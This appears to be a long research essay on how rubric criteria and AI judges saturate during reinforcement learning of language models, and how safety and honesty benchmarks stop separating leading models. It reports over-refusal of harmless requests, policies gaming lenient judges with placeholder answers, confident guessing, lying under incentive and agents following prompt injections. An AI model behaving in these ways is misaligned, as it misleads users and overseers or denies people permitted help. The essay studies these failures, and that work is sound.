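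Filtering also affects right and wrong answers differently. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard problems, dynamic sampling amplifies the advantages of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Most wrong answers to a hard problem come from groups in which every answer is wrong, where their advantage is zero. Filtering removes those groups, leaving only the wrong answers in mixed groups, where their advantage is negative. The rare right answers are nearly always in mixed groups already, so filtering changes little for them. By the same reasoning, filtering on a nearly saturated honesty criterion would mostly strengthen the push towards answers that pass, while the rare failures would get about the same negative advantage as before.

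None of this recovers a distinction missing from the scores. In the example with four answers, the total rewards differ because of helpfulness, so dynamic sampling keeps the group, but the honesty score still cancels out. If every answer to a prompt is equally helpful and contains an invented source that the rater misses, the prompt appears solved and the software discards it.

*RuACT* compares training methods on two medical benchmarks. Ordinary group-relative training averaged 45.6%, a version with dynamic sampling averaged 47.8%, and the full RuACT method averaged 48.2%. The full method splits saturated criteria into finer ones and also teaches the policy to meet criteria that every answer fails. Most of the improvement came from discarding groups, as dynamic sampling does, and did not require finer criteria. But these benchmarks measure the quality of medical answers, and a method could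 do well on them without making a model more honest.

### When scores differ only slightly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that nearly equal rewards can also slow training. They prove that when the reward has low variance across the answers a policy is likely to give, the policy improves slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises tenfold.

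They tested this by training a model with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts from *UltraFeedback*, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for the true quality of an answer. One reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were much closer together. The policy improved more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones, which correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Across the handful of reward models tested, the correlation between reward variance and the improvement in true quality after one pass through the data was 0.83. These results are about overall quality, so they apply to honesty only by extrapolation.

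Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which partly compensates for small gaps, regardless of what caused them. Rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 4.99 give the same advantages as 5, 5, 5 and 1 (ignoring ε), so a judge's tiny errors can have as much influence as a serious fault.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on harmlessness. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, used it to measure the reward gap between the two answers in each pair, and then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps. They used each reward model to train a policy and had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table shows how often the policy won when they started from Llama-2-7B.

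| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| The 60% with the largest gaps | 86.3% | 93.4% |

These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several cutoffs and reported the best one. When they instead kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing.

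Labels seem to be unreliable when the gap is small. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs again, 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time for the fifth with the largest.

Applying this filter to honesty would be risky because the first reward model measures the gaps. If it cannot detect an invented source, it will assign a small gap to two answers that differ only in that respect. The filter would then remove the pairs that could have taught the next reward model to detect the difference.

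Developers can also keep all the pairs and give more weight to those with a clear winner. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues asked raters whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied the pair's training loss by 1, 2 or 3. The resulting reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% without the multiplier. On the safety questions, which test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is unsafe, the score rose from 90.5% to 93.2%. A tie would have a multiplier of zero and therefore no effect on training.

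### Missing signal and misleading signal

When all the answers in a group are honest, a tie on honesty is correct. The policy learns nothing about honesty from that group, but there is nothing wrong with the update, because helpfulness is a reasonable basis for choosing which answers it should imitate.

If the first of the four answers contains an invented source that the rater missed, the scores and advantages are the same as before. But the advantage of +1 now makes the invention more likely, along with everything else in the answer. Over many groups, the damage depends on whether the missed fault is related to the scores that still vary. If answers with invented sources are no more helpful than others on average, the pushes for and against fabrication should roughly cancel out. If an invented source makes an answer seem more helpful, as it easily might, the policy learns to fabricate,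 and more training makes the problem worse.

A dimension can also mislead without being saturated. The honesty scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for example, ranks a confident guess that happens to be right above a correct answer that expresses reasonable doubt, so giving that scale more weight would increase the reward for unwarranted confidence.

The safety audit found a similar problem in the labels from an AI judge. The most common preference, in 295 pairs, was for an answer the judge called helpful compliance over one it called a justified refusal. These labels are hard to reconcile, because if refusing a request is justified, complying with it should not count as simply helpful. The combination disappeared when the researchers made both answers share labels for the prompt.

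Razin and colleagues also observed the difference between a missing and a misleading signal in training. They compared four public reward models, and one produced the highest reward variance for every policy they trained. Training with that model also increased its own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match.

More variation is not enough to repair a saturated criterion. *RuACT* measured how often each set of criteria gave two answers different rewards, and how well those rewards agreed with a separate AI judge's view of which answer was better. Ties counted as half right.

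| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With finer criteria added | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled finer criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs but agreed least with the judge. A developer who checked only whether the scores varied would have picked the worst of the three.

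## What happens to rubric criteria during reinforcement learning?

A criterion that separates answers at the start of training can stop doing so once the policy has learned to meet it. Several research groups tracked this in 2026 and found that on many criteria, every answer in a group received the same mark. Replacing or refining those criteria usually improved the policy a little. In some runs, though, the judge was giving full marks for things the answers did not contain, and making the criterion harder does not fix that problem.

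### How many criteria stop separating answers?

*RuACT* has the most detailed count. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical questions for 200 steps. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, marked every answer as passing or failing each criterion in that question's rubric. This gave 122,768 observations, each covering one criterion and one group of eight answers.

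All eight answers passed in 35.69% of the observations, and all eight failed in 25.19%. Only the remaining 39% gave the training algorithm a difference between answers to learn from. The average rubric had between nine and ten criteria, of which about 3.4 were saturated (every answer passed), 2.4 were out of reach (every answer failed), and 3.8 separated the answers.

These shares hardly moved during training. The share of groups with at least one saturated criterion rose from 89% to 91%, less than I would expect if the policy were steadily mastering its rubrics. One likely reason is that the policy probably never saw the same question twice, since the run used 12,800 groups from a pool of 17,926 questions. The figures compare different criteria at different stages, so they don't show how any single criterion changed over time.

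In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual criteria while training a model of the same size to write video scripts, with two passes through the same 5,393 requests. They plotted the share of initial criteria on which all eight scripts in a group had, at some point, received full marks. The curve steepens later in training, so criteria saturated faster as the model improved.

Saturation was much less common in Tian and colleagues' main experiment than in the medical run. They replaced any saturated criterion that appeared, which happened about 31% of the times a request came up. In the medical run, about 90% of groups had a saturated criterion.

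The difference probably comes partly from how the rubrics were written. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote each script rubric after comparing eight scripts from the untrained policy, and was told to leave out anything that nearly all of them did equally well. The medical rubrics came from an existing dataset. Writing a rubric after seeing the policy's own answers seems to delay the ceiling, though the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

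*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* counts the groups in which every answer got the same total reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to alternate between answering prompts and writing the rubrics on a fixed schedule. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then 44% at step 1,000. That jump may be partly chance, since it is a single reading from 100 prompts. In a later run with a better schedule, the training signal disappeared mostly at the top of the scale. Every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of the groups with identical rewards, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2% of them.

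Small groups also make criteria look saturated when they are not. When Tian and colleagues kept only four scores from each group of eight scripts, the rate of false saturation was 13.2%, and when they kept six it was 4.7%. Even with groups of eight, a policy that invents a source in one answer out of 20 would produce no invented sources in about 66% of groups.

### Splitting a saturated criterion

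*RuACT* describes a way to get differences back from a saturated criterion without changing how much it counts:

1. The judge marks the eight answers, and the software picks up to three criteria that all of them passed.
2. Another model proposes up to five finer criteria for each. It sees the question and the original criterion, but none of the answers.
3. The judge marks the same eight answers on the finer criteria. The software throws out any that all eight pass or all eight fail. If too few are left, the proposing model gets one more try.
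4. Up to three finer criteria per question go into the reward. Those that come from the same original share half of its weight, and the original keeps the other half.

If the original criterion has weight w and m finer ones remain, answer i earns

(w / Z) × [½ eᵢ + ½ × (finer criteria passed / m)]

from them, where eᵢ is 1 if the answer passes the original and Z is the total positive weight in the rubric. Every answer passed the original, so only the second half can separate them. An answer can never earn more than w / Z, so the subject of the criterion does not become more important than the rubric's author intended.

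One example in the paper is the question of which muscles people use to breathe out. All eight answers explained that the abdominal muscles contract and raise the pressure in the abdomen, as the rubric specified. Each of the three finer criteria required the role of one particular muscle.

| Number of answers | Finer criteria passed | Share of the weight earned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
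| 2 | 2 of 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 50% |

Some of these verdicts look wrong. One finer criterion required the answer to state that the transversus abdominis compresses the abdomen to raise the pressure inside. An answer saying that this muscle "contracts to increase abdominal pressure, assisting in expelling air" failed. Another answer passed after saying that it "contracts to tighten the abdominal wall", which doesn't mention pressure. The paper prints only extracts, so the rest of each answer may justify its verdict. But if the verdicts are mistakes, the policy was learning from noise in a case the researchers chose as an illustration.

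Usable finer criteria were also hard to find. The judge tried out 93,523 candidates, and all eight answers got the same mark on 64% of them. The method kept only 21%. During training, the share that all eight answers passed rose from 43% to 54%, so the finer criteria were becoming too easy as well.

### Did the finer criteria help?

The full method also deals with criteria that no answer passes. It shows these criteria to a frozen copy of the policy and trains the policy towards the copy's word choices, but only if an answer written with the criteria in view scores higher overall than all eight ordinary answers. The policy is often already able to meet these criteria. On a sample of 100, the untrained model passed 1% of the time when it answered normally and 91% when the prompt stated the requirement.

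The table gives average scores on four medical and scientific benchmarks, for two sizes of model.

| Training method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group-relative training | 45.04% | 56.52% |
| Extra weight on criteria that separate answers | 45.27% | 57.28% |
| Splitting saturated criteria only | 46.98% | 57.34% |
| Teaching unreached criteria only | 46.29% | 57.59% |
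| Full method | 47.17% | 59.12% |

For the larger model, splitting alone gained 0.8 points, hardly more than changing only the weights. For the smaller model, splitting accounted for most of the improvement. All the experiments used one random seed, so I wouldn't read much into differences of less than a point. A second AI judge also ranked the full method first at both sizes.

The control with shuffled criteria is better evidence that splitting criteria captures real differences between answers. On 300 new groups of answers, the finer criteria raised agreement with a separate judge by three points, while the shuffled criteria lowered it.

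The improvement is small, however. This measure counts tied pairs as half right. Excluding ties, a rough calculation suggests that the original and finer criteria each ordered about 62% of pairs correctly. Splitting the criteria therefore seems to have broken ties with about the same low accuracy the rubric already had on other pairs.

The separate judge found that answers differed in quality on 71% of saturated criteria, but on only 29% of the criteria that every answer had failed. If the judge's scores were mostly random, we would expect these two figures to be closer together, unless its scores happen to vary less near zero. However, the researchers ran this test on the model before training, when its answers may have differed more than they did later.

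### Replacing criteria outright

Tian and colleagues remove a saturated criterion from the rubric. GPT-5.4 compares the eight scripts, looks for a difference in quality that the remaining criteria don't measure, and writes a replacement worth the same number of points. The judge then scores the same scripts on the replacement, and the new scores count in the current update. The software replaces at most three criteria at a time.

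In one case, all eight scripts had full marks for including everything the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its own clues. A script whose ending properly explained them kept full marks. Another got zero because it revealed that its ghost was really a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Replacement criteria restored a difference between the scripts 78% of the time. The researchers also tested whether a replacement should describe a quality to reward or a flaw to penalise. GPT-5.4 graded scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures, and the table shows the average over four training runs.

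| Rubric for each request | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements describe a desired quality | 73.96 |
| Replacements may do either | 74.63 |
| Replacements describe a flaw seen in the scripts | 75.80 |

Criteria about flaws also took longer to saturate. When the policy was given the same requests again, 24.5% of the criteria about flaws had saturated, compared with 34.1% of those about desired qualities. Both figures exclude replacement criteria on which no response had ever scored below the top mark. Periodically revising a rubric shared by a whole category of scripts raised the score by only 1.08 points over a fixed version.

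GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the final test, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly. Five computer science PhD students therefore compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the script from the flaw-based method in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, a convincing margin despite the small sample.

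Rewriting a rubric does not always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to the same task, and both scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics, at 71.61 and 70.37. They argue that such methods can discard criteria that still separate answers. This seems plausible, but they did not test whether it caused the low scores.

### Training the model that writes the rubric

A system called RACE uses the better schedule in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. It trains the policy until too many groups of responses have high and nearly equal rewards, with the threshold initially set at 40% of groups, averaged over recent steps. The same model then practises writing rubrics until it stops improving, and goes back to answering prompts.

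For this practice, RACE saves pairs of answers from groups where the answers varied but the rewards did not. It skips groups whose answers were nearly identical, since no rubric could usefully rank them. Stretches of policy training lasted 27.0 steps on average in the first half of the run and 21.4 in the second. This fits the idea that rubrics stop distinguishing a policy's answers sooner as the policy improves, but the software was also adjusting the threshold to aim for stretches of 25 steps.

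RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. The fixed schedule averaged 71.3, and four methods whose rubrics stayed the same throughout training averaged between 70.1 and 71.1. Most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so a lenient AI judge is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the comparison scores came from earlier publications. RACE also fell to 71.4 when the researchers aimed for shorter stretches of training or filtered out fewer groups, so most of its advantage depends on these settings.

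RACE slowed the loss of signal but did not stop it. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed near 24.5%, but the average spread of rewards within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064.

I also see a risk in how the model learns to write rubrics. It earns a reward when its new rubric widens the gap between two saved answers in the direction the old rubric favoured. If the old rubric had scored an answer with an invented source slightly above an honest one, the model would earn a reward for widening that gap, because nothing in this step checks which answer is better.

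### Full marks for missing content

Splitting and replacement both treat a full set of passes as a sign that the policy has met a requirement. *MetaRubric* gives good reason to doubt this, because its training reward rose while scores from a stricter panel of judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three of its models agreed, but this rule was the same throughout, so its strictness alone should not make scores decline.

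In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varied by region. The rubric required a question about where the patient lived. The answer included only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passed it.

To measure how common such errors are, the researchers had GPT-5.5 make two separate edits to each of 1,000 answers that the judge had passed on some criterion. One edit deleted the required content and kept the generic statements around it. The other deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often each judge still passed the answer.

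| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The middle column would be near zero for a careful judge. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the deleted content in some answers, but that would explain these results only if most of the deletions had failed.

Errors on this scale can produce a false ceiling. Suppose a judge passes 82% of answers that lack the required content, and its errors are independent. In groups of eight answers where none contains that content, all eight will pass about 20% of the time. The real figure could well be higher, because answers from one policy resemble each other and the judge will tend to make the same error on them. Software that uses only the marks would then class the criterion as saturated and split or replace it, even though the policy had never met it.

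MetaRubric's remedy is to have the judge score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of these three scores counts, so an answer that gets 1 for satisfaction but 0 for content earns nothing for that criterion. The method also rewords and reweights criteria during training, and separately rewards answers from which a small model can extract the relevant facts.

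MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, to 78.4%, from 72.4% under ordinary group-relative training. A different variant of the training algorithm reached 76.6% with no change to the rubric, so much of this gain is possible without the new scoring rules. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, the same variant scored slightly higher than MetaRubric (13.28 versus 13.02). Removing the checks on content and evidence lowered MetaRubric's score there by 1.2 points, while freezing the criteria and their weights lowered it by 3.2. Each configuration had only one training run.

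The researchers also trained a new policy on the finished rubric from the start. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 10.56 that ordinary training achieved with the original rubric. Criteria that suit a policy late in training may be wrong for the early stages.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured the gap between a training judge and a stronger judge throughout training. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions. These are the averages for the largest model over steps 400 to 600:

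| Measure | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the training task | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Benchmark score from the training judge | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| Benchmark score from the stronger judge | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The medical benchmark is HealthBench-Hard, so part of the drop from 98.0% to 68.5% probably reflects harder questions. Harder questions can't explain the gap between the two judges, because both graded the same answers. In medicine, the gap grew from 29 to 44 points during training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising.

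Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias could not produce this pattern, since the bias would move its whole curve up or down without changing the shape. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the policy's style changes. But the answers did get visibly worse. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. On about 40% of the medical criteria, the training judge gave a pass and the stronger judge gave a fail. The reverse happened on at most 3.1% of criteria.

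The proposed remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's score for the largest model rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This is a useful gain for a method that takes almost no extra effort, but gaps of 38 and 30 points between the judges remained. The method also cannot restore a difference on a criterion that every answer passes.

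Yang and colleagues got their worst medical result, 27.0%, from a method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which answers differ. *RuACT* reports a small gain from a similar rule. Training length may explain the conflict. The *RuACT* runs stopped after 200 steps, while the decline in Yang and colleagues' longer medical runs began only after about 240, though steps in the two studies may not be equivalent. If training length is the explanation, some of the gains from short runs might disappear with longer training.

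### How close do these runs come to honesty and safety?

None of these experiments was built around an honesty or safety criterion, so applying their results to either is an extrapolation. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and AI judges did most of the scoring except on benchmarks with fixed answers. A more capable policy would probably saturate the same rubrics faster. A better judge should give less credit for missing content, but the deletion test suggests that a somewhat newer small judge does not solve the problem.

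*MetaRubric* has the criteria closest to honesty. Its PubMedQA rubrics deduct points when an answer makes unsupported claims or overstates what the abstract found. In one illustration, the policy made more overstatement errors than evidence-use errors, so the method raised the penalty for overstatement from 6 points to 8 and lowered the reward for using evidence from 6 to 5. However, the PubMedQA result is the share of correct yes, no or maybe answers, and a model can improve on that while overstating its evidence as often as before.

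The most direct figure for safety comes from testing RACE's rubrics on RewardBench 2, which measures whether a judge using them picks the better answer. Compared with rubrics from the fixed schedule, RACE's raised the judge's accuracy in the other five categories but lowered it from 43.5% to 41.6% on safety. The judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a conventional reward model scored 97.3% in the same category. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the results at least show that rubrics can get better at separating answers in general without getting better at recognising the safe one.

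Splitting an honesty criterion could also backfire when all the answers are honest. The software would keep searching for a finer criterion that some answers fail, and it might choose one such as "states the limits of every study it mentions". The policy would then learn to add unnecessary caveats.

Replacement carries a more serious risk, because the reward no longer penalises a relapse on a criterion that has been removed. Tian and colleagues checked for this by scoring new scripts on the removed criteria. At the end of training, 90.4% of the scripts still got full marks on them. The other 9.6% fell short on a criterion that all eight scripts in a group had once met perfectly. Some of these lapses would have happened anyway, since eight perfect scripts do not show that the policy always met the criterion, and there is no matching figure for a policy trained with the old criteria still in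 place. Such lapses hardly matter in a video script, but a failure rate of nearly 10% would be alarming if the removed criterion were "does not invent sources", and the training reward would not reflect it. Splitting is safer because the original criterion keeps half its weight, so an answer that starts to fail it still loses reward.

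## Do current safety and honesty tests still separate the leading models?

Developers use fixed tests to compare finished models, and scores on these tests reach a ceiling much as they do on training criteria. Almost all of Anthropic's recent models score between 97% and 100% on blunt requests for harmful help. Scores differ more when a test includes harmless requests that look suspicious, gives the model a computer to work with, or asks questions the model can't answer. Some of those differences reflect excessive caution or missing knowledge more than safety or honesty.

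### How saturated are the benchmarks?

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index based on the scores of the five best models:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth-best, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which requires a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

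The finding that about half of the tests are saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests don't dominate the results. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions, and 6.7 points separate the best model from the fifth. The researchers calculate its standard error as if it had about 29 questions, which gives a standard error of 8.6 points and an index of 0.55. With all 817 questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the index practically zero. For MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using all 500 questions would lower the index from 0.92 to about 0.14.

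When the researchers used the ordinary standard error instead, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The ordinary standard error isn't obviously better, because it ignores noise from sources such as prompt wording. Still, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact count of 29.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the maximum. LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99, although the best models score only about 79% on it. So some of the 29 benchmarks are probably "stagnated" rather than "saturated", in the researchers' terms.

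Most of the 60 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or programming. AIR-Bench tests safety, while TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and FACTS Grounding test whether answers are correct or supported by a document. RewardBench tests reward models, partly on safety. None of these five checks whether a model says what it believes, so the result is mostly about capability, and applying it to honesty is an extrapolation.

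*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that saturation weakens any inference from a small gap in scores but doesn't prove a benchmark invalid. It cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Harmless answers to harmful requests

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on how it tested a model, with its major releases. One regular test gives the model single requests that plainly break the company's rules and measures the share that get a harmless response. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports the scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the Mythos Preview card, reports those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

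| Model | Harmless responses | Other responses per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 99.2% | about 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 22 |

The failure counts differ by a factor of more than three, although the percentages look almost the same. Some of this difference may come from the tests, which Anthropic changes between system cards. It added requests about high-yield explosives for Opus 4.6 and about illegal drugs for Mythos Preview.

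More recent models have perfect scores on some topics. In its summaries of tests up to October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, and that Opus 5 gave a harmless response to every harmful single request about child safety. But on single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response 95.64% of the time, slightly less often than Opus 5. An average across topics could easily hide a lower score like this.

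### What did harder requests separate?

By early 2026, Anthropic considered its single-request tests saturated. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attempt to replace them. The original test had 6,000 handwritten prompts. The new one had 140,000 synthetic prompts in English, half harmful and half harmless, covering 14 areas of the company's rules.

Anthropic made the harmful prompts harder by hiding their purpose. For example, a request for help recruiting teenagers into sex work became a question about how to find young people without family support and manage their "relocation". Anthropic made the harmless prompts harder by adding academic framing or elaborate justifications, which can look like a pretext.

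| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.18% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.28% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.62% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.40% | 8.50% |

The harder harmful requests barely changed the scores. The test used so many prompts that even the 0.1-point gap between the two Opus models was statistically significant, but Anthropic examined their answers and found no meaningful difference in safety. Failure rates are more informative for the other models. For example, Sonnet 4.5 failed 2.2 times as often as Opus 4.5.

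The harmless requests separated the models much better. In one, a user gave a long account of being a medical student and then asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused because the account seemed designed to make the request look legitimate, while Opus 4.6 answered. But Opus 4.6's refusal rate was already down to 0.04%, so the new test also has almost no room left to measure improvement.

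Safety tests can still show large differences between models from different companies. *RefusalBench* tests models on prompts about biological research. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusals of harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's main score subtracts the second rate from the first, so Grok gets at least 92 points out of 100 and Kimi at most 9. The two models would look about equally good if judged only on dangerous prompts. However, this difference is in usefulness and doesn't show that Grok is safer than Kimi.

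To separate the leading models, a test's harmless requests also have to be hard. XSTest has 450 prompts, some harmless but dangerous-sounding and others unsafe, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test as saturated.

Models with similar scores can also differ in ways the scores don't measure. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on about 700 ambiguous requests. Opus 4.6 refused to say which demographic groups a nerve agent would affect fastest, while Opus 4.5 treated this as a question about emergency medicine. But Opus 4.6 was less cautious than Opus 4.5 with a question about machining a gun part. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 but tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation.

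### Agents still fail often

Models fail far more often when they can take actions. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working as a programming agent receives each of 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware, ten times. In another, a model controlling a computer receives 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. The table shows the share each model refused without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

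| Model | Harmful programming requests | Harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The best scores on these tests are clearly below the maximum. The tests separate the old Haiku from the newer models, but they may not separate the newer models from each other. If a model tends to treat the same request the same way each time, the programming test has closer to 61 independent results than 610. The standard error of the 7.5-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 would then be about 6.5 points. Comparing the two models request by request would probably reduce that error, but a test needs enough different requests as well as room for better scores.

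Letting an attacker try repeatedly also makes rare failures visible. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will follow them. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 83.2% against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. If the attempts were independent, the two newer models would have resisted about 99.5% and 99.9% of single attempts, so a single-attempt test would have scored them almost the same.

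### Guessing and lying

Some tests of factual knowledge still show very wide gaps between models. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The table shows this rate for four models, as a share of the questions each failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis published the figures for Claude and Gemini in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

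| Model | Guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at maximum reasoning effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at high reasoning effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. It is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the questions a model got right. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 15 of the other 30, while a second answers 30 correctly and guesses on 14 of the other 70. Their rates are 50% and 20%, but users get almost the same number of wrong answers from each.

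Guessing bears on honesty because a confident guess gives the user a false impression of what the model knows. But it isn't the same as lying, which means stating something the model believes to be false. A wrong answer on AA-Omniscience may be a sincere mistake or a bluff, and the rate doesn't distinguish them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the test under factuality and truthfulness, which seems right.

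Averaging honesty tests into one score would hide how Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5. On factual questions, Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers but did better once Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones. It did worse on MASK, which gives a model an incentive to contradict its own beliefs. It did better on a test of how often a model used a programming solution it had found and didn't tell the user.

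Anthropic also had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. The reviewer scored each behaviour even in sessions where that behaviour was unlikely to come up, which pushes every model's scores towards the good end. For example, if one session in 20 gives a model an occasion to lie, and it lies in half of those, its overall rate is 2.5%. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

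### An index that counts both kinds of error

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index combines adapted versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

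Each model gets harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Because answering harmless requests counts toward the score, a model can't get a top score by refusing everything, and two models that refuse the same share of harmful requests can still get very different scores.

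A combined score can also give very different models the same mark. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 67, and so would a model that answers every harmless request but refuses only half of the harmful ones. Most people would much rather trust the first model with dangerous information. Anyone using the index therefore needs to see both rates as well as the total.

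The firm tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined user could get out of each model. But a commercial model may do well because of a filter around it, so the index doesn't cleanly compare how the models themselves behave.

The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It measures part of safety but not honesty, because Artificial Analysis has left deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) for later versions. Covering only widely condemned harms makes it easier to agree on the right answer, but Anthropic's models were already near 99% on requests of this kind. Most of the differences between models will probably come from the adversarial test and the harmless requests.

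### Ten questions in place of hundreds

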